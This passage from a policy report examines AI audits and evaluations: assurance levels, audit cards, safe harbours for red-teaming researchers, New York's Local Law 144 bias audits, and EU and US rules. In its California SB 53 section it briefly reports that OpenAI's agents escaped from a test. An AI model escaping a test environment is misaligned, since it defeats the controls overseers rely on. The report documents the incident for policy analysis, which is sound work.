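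Some critics would reject even a well-funded system. *Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad*, an essay from the campaign group ControlAI, argues that evaluators are not really independent of AI companies and that evaluations shift the burden of proof to outsiders. If a company may release a model unless someone shows that it is dangerous, outsiders have to find the danger, usually with less time and information than the company has.

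This criticism is fair for an evaluation that only looks for dangerous abilities. It applies less to an audit of the company's own claims, such as Apollo's examination of four statements about OpenAI's models, because the company has to produce evidence and the auditor can conclude that it isn't good enough. But under a voluntary arrangement, the company still decides what happens after that conclusion.

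### Four levels of assurance

An audit report is easier to trust if readers know how much the auditor verified and how much came from the company. Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels to indicate this. At the lower levels, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can draw conclusions mainly about one system, while at the higher levels the auditor accepts less without checking and examines the whole organisation.

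Brundage and colleagues designed the levels for companies that build the most capable models, but the lender is a simpler example. Suppose the lender claims its model passed a fairness test before launch. The table shows roughly what an auditor might do at each level and what could still go wrong.

| Level | What the lender's auditor might do | What could still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | Read the test report and test the model the lender supplies | The lender left out failed tests or supplied another model |
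| AAL-2 | Also read internal records, interview staff and examine how the lender approves its models | Staff deleted or never kept some of the records |
| AAL-3 | Collect most evidence directly from the lender's systems | A determined lender hid a system from the auditor |
| AAL-4 | Confirm independently that no important system or record is missing | Honest mistakes and faults that nobody knows how to detect |

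In January 2026, Brundage and colleagues judged that current practice reaches AAL-1 at best. They recommended AAL-1 as a starting point for all developers of the most capable models and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. They considered AAL-3 and AAL-4 not yet technically and organisationally feasible. At AAL-4, an auditor could rule out any significant deception by the company, which would probably require tools such as the cryptographic proofs and secure chips described earlier, in versions that work for the largest models.

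METR's eleven-week study of Anthropic's research had much of the access that AAL-2 calls for, but it examined one question rather than the whole company. An auditor covering security, misuse and internal decision-making in the same depth would need a much bigger team or much more time.

Parts of a long audit may be out of date by the time it ends. Brundage and colleagues therefore want auditors to state the assumptions behind each finding, and they want the finding to lapse automatically when an assumption no longer holds. They suggest periodic in-depth reviews of things that change slowly, such as a company's safety culture, and automated monitoring of things that change quickly.

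An assurance level describes the strength of the auditor's evidence, not the safety of the system. An auditor could establish with great confidence that a company's safeguards are poor, so a company that advertised an "AAL-2 audit" without publishing the auditor's conclusions would be telling customers very little.

### What an audit report should disclose

Readers also need to know the circumstances of the audit. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) propose a short standard summary that covers the auditor's identity, the scope, the methods, the access, the integrity of the process and any review of the work. Most of the existing evaluation reports they examined left out important information of this kind, such as conflicts of interest and the evaluators' type of access.

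The lender's card might show that the lender paid the auditor 30,000 and has no other business with them. It might also show that the auditor measured the approval gap but not the model's accuracy, used 2,070 applicants from each group, and saw the model's scores but not its weights. Under "integrity of the process", the auditor would disclose that the lender read a draft and asked for two changes. Under "review", they might report that a second firm repeated one test in ten. A reader could see at once that the audit offers no evidence on whether the model wrongly refuses people who would repay.

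Governments are moving towards similar standards. *What information should AI evaluators share?*, from Canada's industry department (ISED), proposes that evaluators disclose as much as possible by default. Readers should be able to judge an evaluation's quality and limits, and other evaluators should be able to repeat it where feasible. The UK's AI Security Institute recommends report templates and wants evaluators to explain their reasoning and uncertainty when they use test results to support claims about the real world.

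Disclosing a test in full can weaken it, because a developer who has the exact questions can train a model to answer them. An audit card avoids most of this problem, since it describes the test without reproducing it. But if the auditor fills in the card, readers have to trust the auditor to be honest. An auditor who wanted to hide that the lender had paid them would probably leave the payment off the card.

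### Testers whom nobody invited

Journalists and academics can avoid many of these conflicts by testing a system without asking its owner. They choose their own questions and can publish without a contract that restricts them. Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations* reports a talk in which Rumman Chowdhury criticised the standard practice of companies writing their own tests and grading themselves.

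In *Outsider Oversight* (2022), Raji, Xu and colleagues looked at how audits work in finance, environmental protection and health, and found that the arrangements vary widely. They argued that audits alone are unlikely to hold the owners of algorithms to account, and that outsiders also need institutions that give them access and legal protection and act on their findings.

A tester may break a company's rules by doing the job. To find out whether a chatbot will help with a crime, a researcher has to ask it for that help, and the request looks much like one from a criminal. The company may suspend the researcher's account, sometimes without an appeal, or threaten legal action. Either response can deter other researchers.

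The Knight First Amendment Institute's *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* summarises two commitments that Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues proposed for companies in 2024. Under a legal safe harbour, the company promises not to take legal action over good-faith research. Under a technical one, it promises not to penalise researchers' accounts for such work. In return, researchers must protect users' privacy and avoid harming people or disrupting the service. The protection would apply even if the research embarrassed the company.

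Some companies responded to this proposal or already had partial protections. The technology journalist Mearian reported in 2024 that OpenAI had extended its safe harbour to "model vulnerability research" and "academic model safety research" after seeing an early draft. Cohere, another developer, allowed deliberate stress testing if researchers reported vulnerabilities properly, but made no explicit legal promise. OpenAI's wording might not protect a journalist who studies something other than a security flaw. A company's promise also can't stop a third party from suing.

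Brundage and colleagues want both policymakers and developers to create safe harbours, but only for auditors who follow established good practice. This requirement would help to exclude people who use "research" as an excuse for misuse. But companies with too much say over what counts as good practice could use the requirement to exclude their critics.

Researchers also need somewhere to report what they find. *In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) calls for standard flaw reports, disclosure programmes at every major developer, and a way to share reports among everyone affected. A prompt that gets round one model's safeguards often works on others, so a researcher who tells only one developer leaves the rest exposed. Publishing the prompt immediately would give criminals the method before anyone can respond.

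Company employees who talk to outsiders may need protection as well. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its policies on sensitive information. According to CNBC, two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed OpenAI had dismissed them for how they communicated with outside evaluators. OpenAI disputed this. Balesni said former colleagues had become afraid to speak to third parties. If he is right, staff will tell evaluators less, whatever the evaluators' contracts allow.

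### From a finding to a repair

Publicity can be enough to get a fault fixed. *Actionable Auditing* found that all three companies named in *Gender Shades* released new versions of their programs within seven months. But publicity works best on companies that sell to the public and on faults that readers can easily understand. A welfare agency has no customers to lose, and few newspapers would report that a language model's monitoring system missed 5 per cent more incidents than its developer claimed.

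A deadline makes it harder for a company to postpone a repair. In software security, researchers commonly report a flaw to the company privately and publish it after about 90 days, whether or not the company has fixed it. A single deadline may not suit an AI model, because a company can add a filter in days but may need months to retrain the model. An auditor could set an early deadline for a temporary safeguard and a later one for the full repair, then repeat the original test with new cases.

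Someone also needs the power to act if the company misses the deadline. Gujarat's factories had good reason to take accurate reports seriously, because the regulator had cut off the water or electricity of about one in ten of them in the year before the experiment. Under September's White House accord, most leading AI companies have promised to work with an outside auditor or evaluator, but the accord gives nobody the power to enforce that promise.

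In October, Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and about 400 other scientists called for an international body to set standards for containing AI systems with advanced hacking abilities. The body would also keep a register of serious incidents, and the scientists want the register to become public eventually. The News International's *Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio join 400 scientists* reports two objections. Henna Virkkunen, the European Union's technology chief, said the EU's AI Act was already sufficient. Yann LeCun, another AI pioneer, attributed the recent incidents to engineering failures rather than existential risk from AI. Even if he is right, a register would be useful, since engineers in other industries learn from shared records of failures.

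Besides a regulator, company boards and government buyers can act. Brundage and colleagues propose giving unredacted audit reports to company boards, which can delay a release, and want governments to require audits before buying AI systems. In Amsterdam, the city official responsible for the welfare model ended its pilot after the disappointing results. He could do so because the city had tested the model before relying on it, and caseworkers could still do the job.

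## Have legal audit requirements produced real checks?

Legal audit requirements have so far produced many reports, but few from which a rejected applicant could learn whether a system treated her fairly. The best evidence comes from New York City's Local Law 144, which covers software that employers use to choose among candidates for jobs and promotions. According to *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), New York became the first place in the world to require bias audits of commercial decision systems when the law took effect in July 2023.

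### What Local Law 144 requires

An employer that uses a covered tool must have an independent auditor examine it every year. The employer must post a summary of the results on its website and tell applicants that it uses the tool. The fine is $500 to $1,500 per violation per day.

The auditor's main task is to calculate an impact ratio for each sex, each racial or ethnic group, and each combination of the two:

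impact ratio = group's selection rate / highest selection rate of any group

Suppose a tool passes 120 of 300 men and 84 of 280 women to the next round. The selection rates are 40 and 30 per cent, so the impact ratio for women is 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75. This fails the four-fifths rule, the US guideline that pymetrics used to check its models. But Local Law 144 sets no minimum ratio, so an employer that posts a ratio of 0.75 has complied with that law. Other laws against discrimination still apply.

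Some tools give each applicant a score and leave the cut-off to the employer. For these, the auditor calculates the share of each group that scored above the median of all applicants. This can hide a large gap among the highest scorers. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 50 of each score above the median. The impact ratio is 1.0. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 15 of them are men, then 5% of the women and 15% of the men get interviews, and the impact ratio for interviews is 0.05 / 0.15 = 0.33.

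### How many employers posted an audit

In autumn 2023, Wright and colleagues had 155 students look for audits and notices from 391 employers, spending up to 30 minutes on each, as a job seeker might. They found 18 audit reports and 13 notices to applicants. Of the 267 employers advertising jobs in the city, 14 (about 5 per cent) had posted an audit. Most of the employers in the sample were companies that hire Cornell University graduates, so the rate may differ in other parts of the job market.

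These figures don't mean that 95 per cent of the employers broke the law, because the law covers a tool only if the employer relies on its output alone, gives that output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. For example, a tool is covered if the employer gives its score 40 per cent of the weight, an interview 30 per cent and experience 30 per cent. If the employer changes the weights to 35, 35 and 30, it isn't covered, because the score no longer outweighs every other factor.

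Employers decide for themselves whether the law applies to them, and outsiders rarely have the information to dispute their decision. Of the 26 employers that answered a follow-up survey, 23 said the law did not apply to them. Wright and colleagues call this situation "null compliance", in which a missing audit could mean the employer has no covered tool, has never heard of the law, or is breaking it.

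Some employers may also have paid for an audit and kept it private. A published ratio of 0.75 could help a rejected applicant or a federal agency sue for discrimination. Wright and colleagues put the maximum fine for not complying at $547,500 a year, and a federal case could cost much more. In a companion study, several auditors said they had clients who had paid for an audit and not published it.

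Secrecy could explain why only nine of the 386 impact ratios in the published audits were below 0.8. The auditors interviewed for the companion study thought many, perhaps most, of the tools on the market would fail the four-fifths rule. The published results are therefore weak evidence that hiring tools in general are fair.

### What the audits contained

In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected every audit they could find up to November 2024. The search took hundreds of hours, partly because the city keeps no central list. They found 116 audits in 44 reports, which covered only about 2 per cent of the 500 largest US companies.

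In this larger collection, 53 per cent of the audits had at least one impact ratio below 0.8. This contradicts the earlier study less than it seems to, because one audit can contain many ratios and a single low one is enough for it to be counted.

Missing data makes even the good results doubtful. In 83 per cent of the audits, the auditor didn't know the race or sex of some applicants and left them out of the calculation. Gerchick and colleagues worked out how much this could matter. If a group has a known applicants, of whom s were selected, and x further applicants are unknown, the group's true selection rate could be anywhere in the range

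s / (a + x) to (s + x) / (a + x)

In the earlier example, 84 of 280 women were selected. If another 100 applicants did not state their sex and all were women, the women's selection rate could be as low as 84/380 = 22 per cent or as high as 184/380 = 48 per cent. With the men's rate still at 40 per cent, the impact ratio could be anything from 0.55 to 1.21.

Under this extreme assumption, 70 per cent of the ratios that Gerchick and colleagues could check might have been below 0.8. The share fell to 28 per cent when they assumed that applicants with unknown demographics had the same mix of race and sex as the others.

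Some audits revealed almost nothing about the tool being audited. The law allows auditors to use test data if there are too few real applicants, and auditors did so in 16 per cent of the reports. One auditor produced the applicants' scores with a random number generator. Random scores give every group similar results whether or not the real tool is biased.

Auditors can also pool data from several employers that use the same tool. An employer can then post an audit that includes few or none of its own applicants, even if the employer uses a much stricter cut-off than the others.

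An auditor can do all this with very little access. The calculation needs only a table of applicants' groups and results, so the auditor may work with less than black-box access and never send the tool an application. Most employers rent their tools from a vendor, and Wright and colleagues note that neither the employer nor its auditor can usually examine the vendor's system or training data. Cen and Alur point out that the city's rules leave the auditor to decide how to access the algorithm, what evidence to collect and how to interpret it.

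### What the State Comptroller found

The New York State Comptroller, who audits public bodies, reviewed the city's enforcement of the law from July 2023 to June 2025 and called it "ineffective" in a December 2025 report. The city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection relied mainly on complaints, but received very few. When the Comptroller's staff tested the city's hotline, 75 per cent of their calls about hiring tools never reached the department, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). One caller was told to complain to the employer.

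The department had also checked the published audits of 32 companies and found one problem. The Comptroller's staff reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential violations, in areas such as the auditor's independence, the data and the methods. The department had not consulted the city's technology office, which could have helped. Both reviews covered only companies already known to have published an audit, so neither could show how many employers should have published one but hadn't.

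Researchers and officials disagree about how much more the city could have done. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gives the department no power to investigate on its own initiative. Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the Comptroller concluded the law does allow proactive enforcement. The department can already read audits posted on public websites, but it may need special power to make a company demonstrate its tool.

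The department replied that it had limited resources and saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. It declined to look into why so few people complain or to set up a process for finding violations that no one has reported. Timko and Schmidt expect stricter enforcement, but their employer, DCI Consulting, sells these audits and benefits if employers expect it too.

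The city's enforcement has since become tougher in general. In September 2026, the department announced a new division of 36 data scientists, technologists and economists to help it build cases. WilmerHale's *Don’t Try This In New York City* (2026) warns employers about Local Law 144, but the enforcement actions it describes, including a $131.5 million settlement with the delivery company DoorDash, concern other laws.

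Some other states regulate hiring tools without requiring an audit. National Law Review's *States Take Aim at AI in Employment Decisions* (2026) describes two of these laws. Since January 2026, Illinois has banned employers from using AI in ways that have a discriminatory effect and required them to tell employees when they use it. Connecticut's SB5, which applies to hiring tools from October 2027, borrows from New York's law but replaces the audit with a detailed notice. It also allows courts to consider evidence of anti-bias testing in a discrimination case, which gives employers some reason to test voluntarily.

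### Audits of large platforms in Europe

The European Union's Digital Services Act has a stronger audit requirement. It applies to online platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU, such as Facebook, TikTok and Google Search. The EU publishes a list of these companies, so a company can't decide for itself whether the requirement applies.

Each company must pay an independent firm to audit its compliance every year. The audit includes checking whether the company has met its duty to assess and reduce the risks its services create, for example through the algorithms that recommend posts. The company must give the auditor access to all relevant data and premises and answer its questions. The auditor can't accept a fee that depends on the result, and can't have sold the company other services related to the audited matters in the previous 12 months.

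For each duty, the auditor gives an opinion that is positive, positive with comments, or negative. If the overall result isn't fully positive, the company has a month to say how it will follow the auditor's recommendations or why it won't. It must publish the audit report and its response, but can remove confidential information. The European Commission can fine a company up to 6 per cent of its worldwide turnover for breaking the Act.

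The first reports appeared in late 2024, and large accounting firms wrote most of them. Unlike a Local Law 144 auditor, these auditors had to say whether the company complied, and the company had to respond publicly to criticism. But some duties are hard to audit. It is much harder to judge whether TikTok has done enough to reduce the risks to teenagers than to confirm that it has written a risk assessment, because the Act doesn't define how much is enough.

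In December 2025 the Commission issued the first fine, €120 million against X, based on its own investigation rather than the audits. It had opened that investigation two years earlier, before any of the audit reports existed. A regulator with its own investigators can use an audit as one source of evidence, but New York's department had done little investigating of its own.

### Self-assessment under the EU AI Act

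The EU's AI Act, which became law in 2024, covers the lender more directly. It classifies systems that assess people's creditworthiness as high-risk, along with many used in hiring and welfare. The developer of such a system must complete a "conformity assessment" of matters such as data quality, accuracy and human oversight before selling or using it.

The Act lets developers do this assessment themselves for most of these uses, including credit, hiring and welfare, although Fortune described it as external. Outside bodies mainly assess some biometric systems, such as facial recognition, and AI in products that already need outside approval, such as many medical devices. The lender in this report's example would therefore check its own model, and the refused applicant would still have no independent auditor.

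Even this self-assessment has not started. The rules for uses such as credit and hiring were due to apply from August 2026, but amendments that took effect in July moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI in regulated products, the new date is 2 August 2028.

The Act treats general-purpose models, such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude, separately. Developers of the most capable ones must evaluate them and reduce any "systemic risks". A Code of Practice from July 2025 sets out one way to do this. Developers that sign it agree to have these models tested by independent outside evaluators as well as internally. They can skip the outside testing if the model is at least as safe as a similar one that has already been assessed, or if they searched early for a qualified evaluator and couldn't find one. The second exception could matter a lot while evaluators are scarce.

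Signing the Code is voluntary. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed, and Meta refused. A developer that doesn't sign must show by other means that it meets the Act's requirements. Those requirements have applied to new models since August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to fine developers a year later. The Code's outside evaluators test the model, but Fortune notes that the Act doesn't explicitly call for audits of the company's own evaluation procedures. The problems METR found with Anthropic's employee survey were in those procedures.

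The table compares the four sets of rules as they stood in December 2026.

| | Local Law 144 | Digital Services Act | AI Act: most high-risk systems | AI Act: Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who is checked? | Employers that judge their tool to be covered | Platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly EU users | Developers of systems for uses such as credit and hiring | Signatories with the most capable models |
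| By whom? | An auditor the employer hires | An auditor the platform hires | The developer itself | The developer and, with exceptions, outside evaluators |
| With what access? | Left to the auditor and employer | Relevant data, premises and answers to questions | The developer's own | Enough access to test the model |
| What is published? | A summary with impact ratios | The report and the company's response, without confidential parts | A declaration and, for most, an entry in an EU database | Summaries where necessary; fuller reports go to the regulator |
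| What follows a failure? | Nothing under this law for a poor ratio | A response within a month; fines for breaking the Act | The developer must fix the system; fines are possible | The regulator can demand changes and fine breaches of the Act |
| Status | In force; 116 known audits by November 2024 | In force; first audit reports in 2024 | Begins December 2027; no assessments due yet | In use; produces model evaluations rather than company audits |

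### Bills and promises in the United States

There is less evidence of how the American measures aimed at AI developers work in practice. California's SB 53, which is in force, requires developers of the most capable models to report certain serious incidents and disclose whether they used outside evaluators, but does not require them to use any. Goyal and colleagues note that even the Hugging Face attack did not trigger the duty to report. The law defines a "critical safety incident" narrowly, in terms of death, injury and catastrophic risk from a model's behaviour outside an evaluation, and OpenAI's agents had escaped from a test. The outside investigation that followed was limited to seven questions agreed in advance, and the investigators could not query the main model involved.

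Two other California proposals, both from 2025, deal with the auditors. As introduced, SB 813 would have let the state's attorney general approve private organisations to certify AI models. Developers with a certificate would have gained some protection in lawsuits over injuries and property damage, which would have encouraged them to seek an audit voluntarily, but also to look for the most lenient certifier. AB 1405 would have made auditors register with the state before carrying out audits required by state law, and given the public a way to report misconduct. Such a register might have helped New York, where the Comptroller questioned whether some auditors were independent.

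Illinois's SB 315 and the FRONTIER Act, a federal bill, both concern outside audits of the companies that build the most capable models. Neither these two nor the California proposals have yet produced an audit, so there is no evidence of how well they would work.

A draft of another federal bill, the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act, would bar states for three years from enforcing laws that "specifically regulate the development" of AI models, according to Sheppard's *The Machine Learning Curve* (2026). Local Law 144 would probably survive because it regulates how employers use a tool, but a state law requiring audits of developers would be at much greater risk.

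The main national commitment for now is the accord that OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, SpaceXAI and Nvidia signed at the White House on 29 September 2026. The companies promised to monitor their systems' capabilities and whether the systems follow human intentions, and to work with "an independent external auditor or evaluator". The accord may have encouraged OpenAI's November agreements with four evaluators. But it is voluntary, so nobody can make a company give an evaluator more time or better access.

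Outside evaluators often have too little time. NPR reports that OpenAI agreed to give SecureBio, the nonprofit that works on biological threats, five business days to test the Astra model before release. SecureBio got four and had to reduce the scope of its work. A voluntary standard that several evaluators have adopted says that an independent evaluation often needs at least 20. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now runs the nonprofit AI Futures Project, told NPR that the companies "can almost dictate terms". He wants laws that require outside evaluations and specify how extensive they must be.

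### The case against mandates

One objection to audit requirements is their cost. An audit takes about the same work whether a tool screens 500 applicants or 500,000, so requiring one burdens small organisations most. Enforcement also costs money, as New York's department complained. In March 2026, the White House called for a single federal AI standard to replace "unduly burdensome" state laws. A company that must meet ten different audit standards could spend more on paperwork than on testing.

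Legislators can reduce this problem by limiting the duty to large organisations, as the Digital Services Act does. That works less well for decisions about individuals, because a small lender can still refuse people unfairly. Auditing a vendor's tool once in depth and then checking how each lender uses it might be cheaper for those lenders. This would be hard under New York's law, because it places its duties on employers and many vendors are outside the city's jurisdiction.

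Critics also argue that nobody yet knows how to do these audits well. Anka Reuel, who studies AI evaluation at Stanford University, told NPR that people haven't worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI systems, and that evaluations get less accurate as systems become more complex. Standards for auditing ordinary tools such as hiring software are also immature. Galdon Clavell and González Sendino (2025), in *What we learned while automating bias detection in AI hiring systems*, list problems with Local Law 144's metrics, data requirements and choice of groups. They sell software for complying with the law, so they have no obvious interest in exaggerating its flaws. A law that requires a poor method could keep auditors using it after better ones appear.

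This is a good argument against writing detailed tests into a statute, but a weaker one against requiring access. A law could guarantee evaluators 20 business days with a model and the right to publish their conclusions, and leave a regulator to update the technical methods. Conrad Stosz of Transluce, one of the organisations assessing OpenAI's models, said it was hard to tell at any given time whether evaluations are sufficient, but that they are among the industry's best evidence about safety.

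The third objection, that mandates lead to box-ticking, has the most evidence. An employer in New York can post an audit based on random numbers and advertise its tool as bias-free. Gerchick and colleagues found one auditor that marked tools as having "passed" even though it didn't know the race or sex of most applicants. They found no published audit in which that auditor had failed a tool.

Most of these faults come from how New York wrote its law, and legislators elsewhere could avoid them. Wright and colleagues propose covering every tool that scores or ranks job seekers, regardless of how much weight employers say they give the result. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers submit audits to a public archive in a standard format. The archive would also preserve old results, which some employers or auditors overwrote by posting the new audit at the same web address.

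A pass mark is more difficult. Wright and colleagues suggest setting a minimum impact ratio, though they accept that any figure would be blunt and somewhat arbitrary. A minimum would give a poor result consequences, but employers could adjust their tools only until they score 0.80, or drop applicants who lower the ratio from the data. It would therefore need random re-checks like those in Gujarat. Employers might also need some legal protection when they publish a poor result and fix the cause, because publishing one currently exposes them to legal risk.

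Buyers, investors and insurers could demand audits without any new law. Miles Brundage told Fortune that insurers were moving quickly, and a company that insures AI risks has donated to his institute, AVERI. An insurer that would have to pay for a failure has good reason to want an accurate audit, but much less reason to care about a harm that nobody can sue over, such as when an applicant is turned down and never learns that the decision was unfair.

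Even New York's weak law may have changed some decisions. One employer told Wright and colleagues that it had complied by no longer using automated tools for jobs in the city. Its hiring didn't necessarily become fairer, since the people who replaced the software may be just as biased, and the law doesn't require anyone to audit them.
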